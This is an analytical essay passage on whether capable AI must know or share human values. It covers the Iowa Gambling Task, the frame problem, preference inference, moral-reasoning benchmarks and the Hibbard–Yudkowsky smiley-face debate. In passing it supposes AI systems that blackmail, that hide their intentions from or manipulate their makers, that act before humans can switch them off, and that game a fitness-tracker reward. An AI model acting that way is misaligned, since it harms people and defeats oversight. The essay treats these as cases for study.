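The philosopher John Haugeland put the thought more bluntly when he remarked that "computers don't give a damn", which *AI's Indifferent Intelligence* traces to a 1979 essay. In *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, a 2006 interview with Costas Pagondiotis, he illustrated the problem of relevance with the sentence "The box was in the pen". A human translator knows that boxes don't usually fit inside fountain pens, so the pen must be a child's playpen. But if the previous sentence mentions missing microfilm, the box may be tiny, and the pen could be a fountain pen after all. A program that worked through combinations of facts about boxes and pens would face an enormous number of them, and even more in a longer text. Haugeland thought a generation of AI researchers had failed to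 overcome this problem, but he didn't know whether anyone could prove it unsolvable in principle.

Language models now handle such sentences easily. In a letter to the New York Review of Books, Dreyfus had challenged optimists to show how the human context "can either be ignored or programmed". Engineers instead let the models learn that context from text. As far as anyone can tell, the models do this without hunger, love or any other need of the kind Dreyfus described.

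Some philosophers would answer that the models still don't understand the sentence. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, argues that understanding anything at all requires caring about the world and being able to take responsibility. That may be right, but a machine without understanding could still outplan its makers. Haugeland's remark can even serve as a warning, since a highly capable machine that doesn't give a damn is what Bostrom feared. Epoché Magazine (2023) quoted the remark in an argument against trusting software with life-and-death decisions.

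### Patients who reason well and decide badly

Better evidence that human thinking needs emotion comes from patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. According to the review *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease* (2022), these patients keep average intelligence and memory but make poor decisions in daily life, often against their own long-term interests. Research on decision-making had traditionally paid little attention to emotion, as Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2018) note in *Twenty Years After the Iowa Gambling Task*. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio explained the patients' poor decisions with the somatic marker hypothesis, which proposes that the brain links situations to the bodily feelings that went with them and recalls those feelings in similar situations. A healthy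 person can then feel that an option is bad before working out why. On Damasio's account, damage to this region prevents the brain from learning the link.

Damasio and his colleagues at the University of Iowa tested the idea with a card game. A player starts with $2,000 and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks, and has to discover from the results how the decks differ. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* (2007) sets out the original payoffs, which come to this for every ten cards:

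| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Total after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

The big wins make decks A and B attractive, but at these rates a player who drew only from them would lose $2,500 over the whole game, more than the starting money. Healthy players gradually moved to C and D, while the patients kept preferring A and B. The researchers also measured each player's skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The review *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (2025) reports that the patients' skin reacted when they won or lost but never came to react in advance in a way that distinguished bad decks from good ones.

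Psychologists have since questioned what the game measures. Deck C counts as a good deck, but half its cards yield nothing, because a $50 loss cancels the $50 win. Deck B pays $100 nine times out of ten. A player who went by how often he won rather than by his total could prefer B even if his emotions worked normally. The payoffs also favor the bad decks at first, because the first loss comes on the third card in deck A and the ninth in deck B. The patients may simply find it hard to give up a first impression. A cognitive explanation of how people learn the game relies more on conscious knowledge of the decks and less on bodily signals.

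Even if Damasio is right about people, a machine could play this game well without emotion. Suppose a program draws ten cards from each deck and records the average result. It breaks even on these 40 cards, because the losses of $250 on two decks cancel the gains of $250 on the other two. The averages show that C and D pay $25 a card, so the program takes its other 60 cards from them and finishes with $3,500. It needs a goal, which is money, and a way to score its options by that goal. The patients fail because an injury removed something that the rest of a human brain relies on, but the program is built differently and doesn't rely on it.

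Damasio's hypothesis leaves room for such substitutes. According to the survey *Unconscious knowledge* (2011), once the brain has learned to link a situation with a feeling, it usually bypasses the body and responds as if the bodily change had taken place. If people can manage with a substitute for the feeling, a machine might be able to use a number instead.

A critic can fairly object that the game leaves out the hard part, because the experimenters have already laid out four decks and decided what counts as winning. The patients do worst in social life, and *Decision Making Profile of Positive and Negative Anticipatory Skin Conductance Responders* (2019) describes how they function poorly there despite adequate scores on standard tests. In a friendship or a job, nobody lays out the options, and a person has to work out which few deserve attention.

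### Heylighen's argument from the frame problem

Heylighen bases his case against the paperclip machine on the frame problem, which is the problem of how a reasoner can find what is relevant without examining everything that might be. In chess, a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns. That makes about 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, possible sequences of moves, which is more than the number of particles in the universe and too many for any computer to check. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000^500, or 10^2000, ways to write a 500-word answer, and in the world of objects and people there is no limit to what might happen next.

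An intelligent system must ignore almost every possibility without examining it. Rules of thumb can help, but a good rule for chess is usually useless elsewhere. A more general method is to keep choosing steps that look like improvements, which requires some way to judge improvement. Heylighen thinks that living things use values to make this judgment. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, he describes values as substitutes for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might have killed it. Evolution has added many other such filters, including pain, fear, curiosity and attachment, and people have added social norms. The filters often conflict, which Heylighen considers an advantage because an extreme plan that passes one will usually fail another.

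A machine that judged everything by the number of paperclips would have no such help. To remove every obstacle to its plan, it would first have to list them, and Heylighen's list, which includes hurricanes, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, is far from complete. Then it would need a strategy for each, and the strategies would interfere with one another. Metal beams keep out termites but rust, and the concrete that replaces them can rot. More computing power wouldn't be enough, even if the machine could use every particle in the universe. He concludes that such a machine is "astronomically unlikely" ever to be in a position to exterminate humanity.

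The arithmetic is right, but it rules out only a machine that checks everything. Bostrom's thesis requires a machine that is very good at choosing actions, which is a much lower standard than always choosing the best one. Companies pursue profit, which is also an open-ended goal, without first listing every obstacle. A company that builds a factory faces rust, storms and termites, so it deals with the likely threats, buys insurance and repairs what breaks. A paperclip machine could do the same, and it would only have to overcome enough obstacles, including enough human opposition, to carry on.

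Heylighen can answer that companies consist of people, who have the filters the machine lacks. The argument then depends on whether a single goal could provide such filters.

### Filters that serve other purposes

People were already arguing about computer chess in the 1960s. *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968) has a section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess", followed by one headed "Nor Can Dreyfus". Modern chess programs can ignore nearly everything and still play well. Such a program can learn an evaluation, a rule that scores each position by how likely the player is to win from it. After each game, the learning procedure adjusts the rule so that its scores fit the results better. The program uses these scores to decide which moves to examine further.

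Suppose a game-playing program looks six moves ahead, three for each side. With 30 choices at every step, it has 30^6, or 729 million, sequences to consider. If its evaluation keeps only the three most promising moves at each step, 3^6, or 729, remain, which is one in a million. That evaluation includes no human concern for fairness, comfort or anybody's feelings. According to Heylighen, a system that ignored every filter independent of its one goal would face the combinatorial explosion again. But this program's filter comes from its goal, because the program learned it by trying to win.

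Heylighen's examples from nature support the same conclusion. He describes how a bat uses echoes to tell insects from obstacles and empty air, which is a good filter of relevance for a bat's purposes. By his account, all such filters in living things derive from a single test, whether the organism survives and reproduces. Evolution applied that test for billions of years and produced creatures with many different wants.

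Mitchell would answer that game-playing programs aren't small minds with odd goals. In her 2021 paper, she warns against taking words such as "goal" literally when applied to software. She points out that the Go program AlphaGo had no humanlike conception of a game or of winning. If a chess program is only a tool, its success may reveal little about what a mind needs. But the frame problem concerns searching through possibilities, so it would arise for a tool as much as for a mind.

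A better answer is that chess is a closed world. The rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and a program can play millions of games and learn the result of each. Heylighen accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance on well-structured problems such as chess, coding and proving theorems. He denies that this carries over to societies, markets or the weather, where information is incomplete and unexpected events are common. The point is serious, because a machine couldn't practise taking over the world a million times and learn from its failures. Evolution did produce filters for the open world, but it needed billions of years, and the animals it produced want food and company more than reproduction itself. Training a machine to make paperclips might likewise give it many wants, but they would come from whatever had helped it make paperclips and need not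 include concern for people.

Acting intelligently in the open world requires purposes, but they need not be good ones. An arsonist and a fire inspector walking through the same warehouse will both notice the blocked exit, the tins of paint and the broken sprinkler. Neither would notice them without a purpose, just as Dreyfus said. A critic may reply that both are human beings who learned about fire in the same way and share thousands of other concerns. That is true, and it bears on how a mind acquires its sense of what is relevant, but a mind that has this sense can still use it to do harm, as the arsonist does.

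### What language models absorb with their knowledge

Language models are Heylighen's main evidence that a system can deal with an open world, and he argues that they do so by absorbing human values along with human knowledge. When a model predicts the next word, a part of the network called the attention mechanism gives more weight to the most relevant earlier words. The model goes straight to plausible answers instead of searching all 10^2000 possible ones. Writers mostly express what their readers will find acceptable, so plausible continuations tend to be decent as well as correct. For example, a model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will normally say that it is wrong. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models.

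Heylighen is right that the models learned their abilities and values from the same text and by the same procedure, but it doesn't follow that the two must stay together. Human writing also contains blackmailers' letters, confidence tricks and histories of successful massacres, and a model that predicts text well has to learn how those go. One of Heylighen's own examples counts against him. He suggests that a chatbot whose user is about to lose his job might search for incriminating evidence about the user's boss and use it for blackmail. He expects engineers to prevent this with guardrails, which means training the system to reject unethical steps. If learned values filtered out unacceptable steps as reliably as he later claims, blackmail wouldn't arise as an option and the guardrail would be unnecessary.

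Heylighen also says that language models have no goals of their own because, unlike animals, they have no body to keep alive. They have "acquired preferences" and take their goals from their users. This is hard to reconcile with the older form of the objection, in which Dreyfus and Haugeland held that only a being with needs or cares could tell what was relevant. Heylighen describes systems that judge relevance very well without needs or cares. A system that pursues whatever goal its user supplies also seems to show the separation of intelligence from goals that he rejects. He can reply that the system's learned values limit which goals it will pursue, at least until further training changes them.

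Heylighen closes by warning that if people allowed AI agents to copy themselves with variations, the agents that spread best would take over, much as parasites do, and might compete with humans for electricity. Such agents would be intelligent and dangerous, and they would have plenty of values in his sense of the word, including filters for whatever helped them spread. Heylighen thus concedes that a capable mind could have values that conflict with human ones. His remaining claim is that today's language models get their sense of what matters from people. Critics can fairly add that, for now, the machines that cope best with the open world all learned from human writing.

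### What an upbringing would guarantee

Even if Mitchell is right that a general AI could get its goals only by growing up in a human society, those goals might still be bad. Children in slave-owning societies learned to find slavery normal, and most swindlers were once told not to lie. The result also depends on the learner. A child and a cat may grow up in the same house, but only the child learns to apologise. What a machine learned from its upbringing would likewise depend on its design and earlier training.

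Mitchell's argument works even if the machine's goals aren't good, as long as it has many of them and they are subject to common sense, so that no single aim could override everything else. A machine like that might be vain or cruel, but it probably wouldn't destroy the planet to make paperclips. This is a reasonable argument against the paperclip story, but it is less reassuring about powerful machines in general, because people with ordinary emotions and a full set of human values have done enormous harm.

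Heylighen traces wars, coups and poisonings to a drive for dominance that evolved because animals had to compete for resources, and he is reassured that AI systems didn't evolve that way. His view implies that machines can be highly intelligent without many human emotions and desires, but Mitchell suspects that general intelligence requires them. If she is right, a generally intelligent machine might have the ambition and jealousy that Heylighen is glad it lacks.

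Mitchell's claim about upbringing is also less comforting than it may seem. She uses it to dispute stories in which people insert a foolish goal into a machine. But if engineers can't insert goals, they can't insert good ones either, and they would have to wait and see what goals the machine developed.

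## Whether a capable system must learn what people value

A machine might have to learn what people value to achieve its goals, whatever they are. It could know this without caring about anyone. If a machine needs this knowledge to succeed among people, ignorance of human values can't explain what the paperclip machine does.

### Why a planner would need to predict people

Suppose a machine built to make paperclips is trying to buy a steel mill from its founder, who will refuse any buyer who plans to dismiss the workers. A machine that considered only price would keep raising its offer and lose the mill to a rival who promised to keep the workers on.

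The results of a machine's actions depend partly on how people respond, and their responses depend on what they want and believe, including what they think is wrong. A machine that predicts results well must therefore have information about what people want. In the expected-utility formula, this information goes into the probabilities, P(o | a). The machine needs it whatever its utility function U is, even if it values only paperclips.

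A machine with something to hide would most need to know what people value, because it would have to predict what would alarm them. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Thoughts on Human Models* that a good psychological model of humans would make it much easier for a system to hide its intentions or manipulate its makers. It could predict which mistakes they were likely to make and which loopholes they would overlook.

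Rough predictions are often enough, however. An insurer can estimate how many drivers will crash next year without knowing what any of them cares about. A machine with overwhelming force might need to know even less about people, as a developer can drain a marsh without learning what frogs prefer. But the machine would first have to acquire that force while people could still switch it off.

The knowledge might also be lopsided. A swindler studies his victims' greed and loneliness closely but has no use for their taste in music. A machine would likewise learn most about the values that affected its plans, including people's main objections to being killed or robbed, since those objections would make them resist.

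### Three explanations of a tea drinker

Predicting what people do is different from finding out what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a limit on inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to work out someone's reward function from their behaviour. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1, and p turns R into a policy π, which states what the person does in each situation. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if p(R) = π. The observer sees only π and has to work out both p and R.

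Ruth's office offers tea and coffee, and she always picks tea. At least three pairs explain this:

| Explanation | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How Ruth chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational tea-lover | 1 | 0 | She takes the drink with the highest value |
| Perfectly irrational tea-hater | −1 | 0 | She takes the drink with the lowest value |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | She takes tea whatever the values are |

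Watching Ruth in more situations doesn't show whether she loves tea, hates it, or chooses it out of habit. Suppose a colleague moves the tea to a high shelf and Ruth fetches a ladder. She might climb it because tea is worth the effort to her, because she hates tea and reliably does whatever is worst for her, or because the ladder is part of her routine. Her behaviour is compatible with any reward function. She might value only music, for example, if the planner that selects her actions ignores her values and always outputs "tea".

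When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. Feeding a pair's reward function to its planner computes Ruth's behaviour, so no pair that explains the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. All three pairs in the table come close to that minimum, because a short program can construct each one from the behaviour. For the tea-lover, the program gives a value of 1 to whatever Ruth does and 0 to everything else, then has her choose the action with the highest value. Turning the tea-lover into the tea-hater takes only two minus signs, one for the values and one for the planner.

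Occam's razor may even favour the wrong explanation. Suppose someone swaps the jars in the kitchen, and Ruth puts salt in her tea. A program that gives a value of 1 to everything she does will conclude that she wanted salt. A more sensible explanation is that she wanted sugar and made a mistake, but it is less simple because it must also specify which of her actions are mistakes. Describing human errors takes a lot of information. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's values would have to separate effects like these from real preferences.

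They therefore argue that the explanation people would accept is more complex than the three in the table. This claim is a conjecture supported by examples, but they prove the result about the simple pairs. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since anyone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation had the shortest code.

The ambiguity matters to a machine that is supposed to help. A robot that poured Ruth tea all day would please her if she loves tea but make her miserable if she hates it. Armstrong and Mindermann define a policy's regret as how much less reward it earns than the best policy would. Using an earlier theorem, they show that whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function gives it at least half the greatest possible regret. The machine can't rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with what it has seen.

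### What would settle the matter

Nearly everyone who met Ruth would say she likes tea. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from such agreement that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People can't learn these assumptions from observation alone, because they need them to interpret what they observe.

Machine-learning researchers often assume that people choose better options more often but sometimes slip. In one version, the probability of choosing an action is proportional to e^R, where R is the action's value. If Ruth took tea on 80 mornings out of 100 and coffee on the other 20, then

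e^(R(tea) − R(coffee)) = 80 / 20 = 4, so R(tea) − R(coffee) = ln 4 ≈ 1.4

On this assumption, Ruth values tea more than coffee, which rules out the possibilities that she hates tea or is acting out of habit. But the method fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly. A man who always allows too little time to reach the station would appear to enjoy missing trains.

Asking Ruth what she values gives the observer more behaviour to interpret. If she always did what was worst for her, she might hate tea and tell everyone she loved it so that they kept giving it to her. The observer has to assume that people are mostly truthful and mostly right about their own tastes. That assumption is sensible, but what people say they value can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

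Another option is to look inside the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, and only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he is betting as though he has it. Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and think the odds favour her, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the cards. If an observer could read her mind like a computer program, the program would calculate the odds from the cards in the first case and analyse Bob's behaviour in the second. To tell which it was doing, the observer would still have to know what the parts of the program stood for, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain.

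None of this would hinder a machine that only needed to predict Ruth. The proof assumes that the observer knows exactly what she will do in every situation, and all three explanations make the same predictions about when she will go to the kitchen, what she will say she likes and what will make her complain. A thief who wanted to search her desk would only need to know that she makes tea at eleven.

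In principle, a simulation of every atom in Ruth's body could predict her behavior without representing her wants. No real machine could run that simulation, so it would need a shorter description of her, and a list of what she seems to want is a very useful one. A machine that reversed every want on the list, and also assumed that she acts against her wants, would predict her just as well. This result is a serious obstacle to building a machine that serves people's real interests, but it does little to weaken the argument that a capable machine would learn what people count as good and bad.

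### How well language models judge moral cases

Language models provide the best evidence of how much of this knowledge a machine can acquire because, as *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues, they absorb human values along with everything else they learn from text. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) tested whether people find the models' moral advice convincing. In one study, participants rated an OpenAI model's explanations as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than those written by other people. A second study compared advice from the newer GPT-4o with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas.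 They judged the model's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, but the difference in nuance was not significant.

Popular ratings don't prove that the advice was right. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with caution, given how difficult the column's questions are. The raters may also have been responding to how the advice was written. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes that argument about a similar experiment, which compared ten answers from ChatGPT with ten by university students. But a system that keeps giving advice most people consider moral must have learned a good deal about what they consider moral, even if some of its success comes from a reassuring tone.

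*MoReBench* (2025) tested reasoning instead of popularity, using marking schemes that 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote for 1,000 dilemmas. Some dilemmas were domestic, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked out of kindness. Others made the machine the decision-maker, for example as a research agent that could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. The schemes contain 23,018 criteria, each weighted from −3 for something critically harmful to +3 for something critically important. Answers earn marks for identifying what matters, weighing it sensibly and giving usable advice, so they can score well whichever option they recommend.

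The researchers tested 14 models on 500 of the dilemmas and had another language model mark the reasoning that each produced before answering. These figures give the percentage of criteria that five of the models met:

| Model | Identifying what matters | Weighing considerations logically | Avoiding harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 69.1 | 65.1 | 83.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.9 | 51.5 | 84.6 |
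| Claude Opus 4.1 | 52.8 | 43.3 | 82.5 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 48.8 | 47.0 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.1 | 26.9 | 79.7 |

All five did best at avoiding illegal or harmful advice, which developers train for heavily. Their lower scores elsewhere may not mean the answers were poor, since a thoughtful answer can evidently miss many of the criteria. As a check on the marking, experts wrote arguments of about 500 words on 30 of the dilemmas. Even their high-quality arguments averaged only 0.53 and 0.55 for the two sides of each dilemma, on a weighted scale where 1 is a perfect score. This scale differs from the percentages in the table.

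The models that were best at mathematics and programming did not also do best on *MoReBench*, which suggests that moral knowledge does not come automatically with general ability. *MoReBench* scores had almost no relationship with results on four well-known tests of ability or popularity, with correlations ranging from −0.245 to 0.216. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose family of models had excelled in mathematics and programming contests, came last of the five models on logic. In one dilemma, it did not identify the risk that students who relied too heavily on an AI chess tutor might stop thinking for themselves and then play worse in tournaments.

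This is only weak evidence that moral knowledge and general ability are separate. The sample is small, with fourteen models, all from 2025 or earlier. The scores also depend on how much reasoning a model writes down. The researchers suggest that larger models may work through some steps without writing them out, which would explain why the smallest model in several families scored highest. When they corrected for length, the largest model scored highest in most families.

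Small changes in wording can affect the moral advice that language models give. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that the models show stronger biases than people do in moral decisions. Most of the models they tested leaned towards answering "no", so rephrasing a dilemma could reverse the advice. A person who gave opposite advice when "Should I stay?" became "Should I leave?" would seem not to have understood the problem. Despite these biases, the models' answers still contain information about what people value.

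Understanding of values across cultures is harder to test, because the people who write the marking schemes are influenced by their own cultures. Of the 53 MoReBench experts, 44 came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, and none came from Africa or China. A separate set of 150 examples asked models to reason within one of five moral theories, all from Western philosophy. The models scored highest on Kant's ethics of duty, at 65.9 per cent. They scored lowest, at 56.7 per cent, on contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements that self-interested people would accept. A high score shows that a model is familiar with what these experts care about, but the same model might do much worse by the standards of a village council in Mali.

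In 2026, Haas and colleagues distinguished moral performance, which is producing acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) takes up this distinction. Haas and colleagues also warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates moral reasoning without having stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes two more difficulties they raise: moral judgments depend on many interacting considerations, and a model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks instead of one.

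These problems matter when deciding whether to trust a model's conscience, but they matter less when judging what it knows. A historian who can argue as either a Stoic or a Confucian knows more about human values than someone who can argue as only one of them. Imitation would show a lack of knowledge only if it broke down in unfamiliar cases, and the reversals that Cheung and colleagues found suggest that it sometimes does.

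### Programs that learned without people

Some machines are extremely capable without having learned anything about human values. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess and Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. Silver and Sutton, both pioneers of reinforcement learning, write in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AlphaZero discovered fundamentally new strategies and changed how people play. Silver led the work on AlphaZero's predecessor, AlphaGo.

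They also list poker and Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces. These are more surprising, because success depends on what an opponent believes. By playing against copies of itself, a program can learn to bet heavily on a weak hand just often enough to keep opponents guessing. It doesn't have to know why anyone would want money, because the rules define winning chips as every player's goal. The paperclip machine had no such rule defining what the grandmother wanted for her mill.

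Silver and Sutton acknowledge that self-play programs never moved from simulations with precisely defined rewards to open-ended problems in the real world. These programs disprove the claim that every capable system must know what people value, but they don't show that a machine could do without this knowledge when it has to deal with people who want different things.

A more modest example is AlexNot, a program with no neural network. Case and Danger built it to solve visual puzzles by searching for short programs that reproduce the patterns (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, 2026). It scored 13.33 per cent on the public version of ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar problems. It never learned from human writing, but its designers gave it rules for recognising patterns that people find natural.

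If the AI systems that solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 learned from human text, they aren't evidence that such ability is possible without knowledge of human values. A theorem about fluids has nothing to do with what anyone wants, but a model trained on that text could have learned about jealousy and manners before it proved the theorem. To test whether such knowledge is necessary, engineers would have to train a comparable system without material that conveys it.

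### Proposals to keep people out of the training

Some safety researchers would like to build a capable system that has no model of people. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an AI designing a transport network for a new city. If it knows a lot about human approval, it may produce a plan that looks good to the people checking it but works badly. They compare it to a student who studies old exam papers instead of the subject. If the system has no model of people, a plan that impresses the inspectors is more likely to be good, because the system couldn't have designed it to impress them.

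Kumar and Garrabrant recognise how hard it would be to remove people from the task. The transport network is for passengers, who want to get to work on time and don't want to wait alone on a dark platform. Even abstract puzzles contain traces of the people who made them. They also allow that modelling humans may be the best way to perform well at many tasks, including some with perfectly clear instructions. If so, developers who avoided it would fall behind those who didn't.

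A related proposal, STEM AI, would train a system only on science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would keep it in a restricted environment and inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't modeling anything outside that environment. The system might fold proteins and prove theorems without learning what it would need to deceive people. It couldn't negotiate with a steel-mill owner, but its discoveries in medicine or materials might be valuable enough to justify building it.

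The developers would have to choose the science carefully. Medicine covers much of what people fear and what they will endure to avoid it, and economics is largely about what they will pay for. Even an engineering manual that specifies the height of a handrail is evidence that people want to avoid falling. A system trained only on pure mathematics and particle physics would learn much less about human life, but it would also be less useful. It might become superhuman in those subjects and still be too narrow to meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

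### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton propose a different way to reduce the dependence on human writing, in which future systems learn mainly by acting and observing the results over long periods. They argue that imitating people can't produce superhuman ability in many important fields, because human data doesn't contain discoveries that nobody has made. The systems' rewards would come more from measurements of the world, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels, than from experts' opinions about whether an action looked sensible.

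Their main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs based on human mathematics, then generated 100 million more by trial and error. Formal proofs contain almost nothing about what people value, so AlphaProof is a better example of ability without such knowledge than a language model that does mathematics.

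But a general system of the kind Silver and Sutton want would learn about people, because people would be part of its environment. One user might tell it whether a cake was tasty or how badly her head hurt. Another might ask it to improve his fitness, and a neural network would turn that request into a reward based on his heart rate, sleep and daily steps. His satisfaction would then help correct the reward, so the system would have to learn what satisfied him to score well. Silver and Sutton compare such a system to a dog, which learns entirely from experience that includes people.

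Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in this way. He expects it to understand people well, but he thinks this understanding would not help make it kind. If it sees a man called Ahmed standing in a queue, it can learn that he wants ice cream, that queuing will get him some in a few minutes and that nobody minds. These facts give it a reason to join the queue only if it already wants ice cream. Hunters and soldiers also work out what their targets want and believe, so that they can kill them.

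On this account, a system rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker might attach the tracker to a paint shaker, even though it knew that its user wanted to get fit. Byrnes is very confident that such systems would be callous unless researchers invented a reward function that made kindness rewarding in itself. The evidence doesn't justify that much confidence, since nobody has yet built a general system of this kind. His narrower claim, that a machine can learn what a person wants in the same way it learns when a shop closes, is more secure.

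Silver and Sutton have each since started a company to pursue learning from experience. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to reach superintelligence with the methods behind game-playing AI and is valued at $5 billion, according to Kahn (2026) in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls it an "anti-LLM" developer, meaning that it opposes relying on large language models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton left another AI company in July 2026 to build a system that learns in real time on about 20 watts.

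Sutton's new company, Oak Lab, aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us", as Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* puts it. Sutton and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, believe the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent must keep correcting its understanding of the world. If they are right, nobody could give such an agent a complete account of people in advance, and it would have to keep learning about them by interacting with them. Neither company has achieved its aims yet, and the strongest general systems still start from human text.

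### Removing a subject from the training data

Developers who do use human text could try to leave out what they don't want a model to know. But if they removed every text that explained how to carry out a cyberattack, the model might still work out some of the methods from what it knew about programming and networks. Someone who understands how software works can often see how to break it.

Knowledge of human values would probably be harder to remove from training data than knowledge of hacking, because people reveal their values in almost everything they write. Even if a developer deleted every book on ethics and every advice column, the model would still learn about values from hotel reviews by guests who hated being lied to about the view, wills that show whom people love, and divorce papers that show what people can't forgive.

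## Whether an intelligent machine could misread what it was told

A machine might know a great deal about what people value and still misunderstand an order. Critics of the paperclip story doubt that a machine able to outwit everyone would make this mistake. Much of the argument on both sides goes back to a proposal for machines that would love people.

### Hibbard's proposal and the tiny smiling faces

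The email *Re: Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky, 2006) quotes at length a 2001 article in which the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed giving intelligent machines "unconditional love for all humans" as their primary emotion. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness from faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more powerful ones as a source of reward. People's happiness would reinforce whatever the powerful machine had just done, and their unhappiness would discourage it.

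Yudkowsky criticised the idea in a draft book chapter that he circulated in 2006. He imagined a neural network that had learned to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, and asked whether it would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face with human smiles. If it did, a superintelligence that took its rewards from the network might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces.

In an earlier email of the same title, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky was assuming a poor implementation. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser of human expressions that was more accurate than any person and would not be fooled by a picture. In *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006), he accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by describing a machine that was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to distinguish a tiny smiley face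 from a human face. He added that even simple neural networks could learn the difference.

A machine trained on examples can learn a different distinction from the one its trainers intended if the examples fit both. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* illustrates this with a story that he says may not be true. Army researchers wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of them, and found that it sorted the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

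Examples alone can't settle what a learner will conclude. For instance, a picture of four pixels, each black or white, can take 2^4 = 16 forms. A concept sorts these pictures into those that are examples of it and those that aren't, so there are 2^16 = 65,536 possible concepts. If a teacher labels ten of the pictures, 2^6 = 64 concepts still fit every label, because each of the other six pictures could be classified either way. Yudkowsky's own example uses pictures 256 pixels on a side, which gives 2^65,536 possible pictures and 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. No teacher could label enough of them to leave only one concept. The learner has to favour some concepts over others, and it may not favour the one its teacher has in mind.

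Hibbard's machine would have seen smiles and frowns during training but no molecular smiley faces, because nobody could make them yet. A rule that counted them as smiles and a rule that didn't would both fit every example it had seen. Yudkowsky told Hibbard that by the time the machine could make them, their vast number would outweigh its makers' frowns.

This calculation shows that a machine could form the wrong concept, but not that it probably would. Engineers don't pick goals or concepts at random, and a learner that knows a lot about the world is less likely to confuse tanks with clouds. Hibbard (2006) made a similar complaint the day after Yudkowsky's email, writing that Yudkowsky had not shown a general problem and had only given examples that "fail trivially".

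Hibbard had also revised his proposal in 2004. In the new version, the machine would keep updating its idea of human happiness, and those it recognised as people would confirm or reject each update. Yudkowsky answered that such a machine might mass-produce things it classed as people, all agreeing that hydrogen atoms were happiness.

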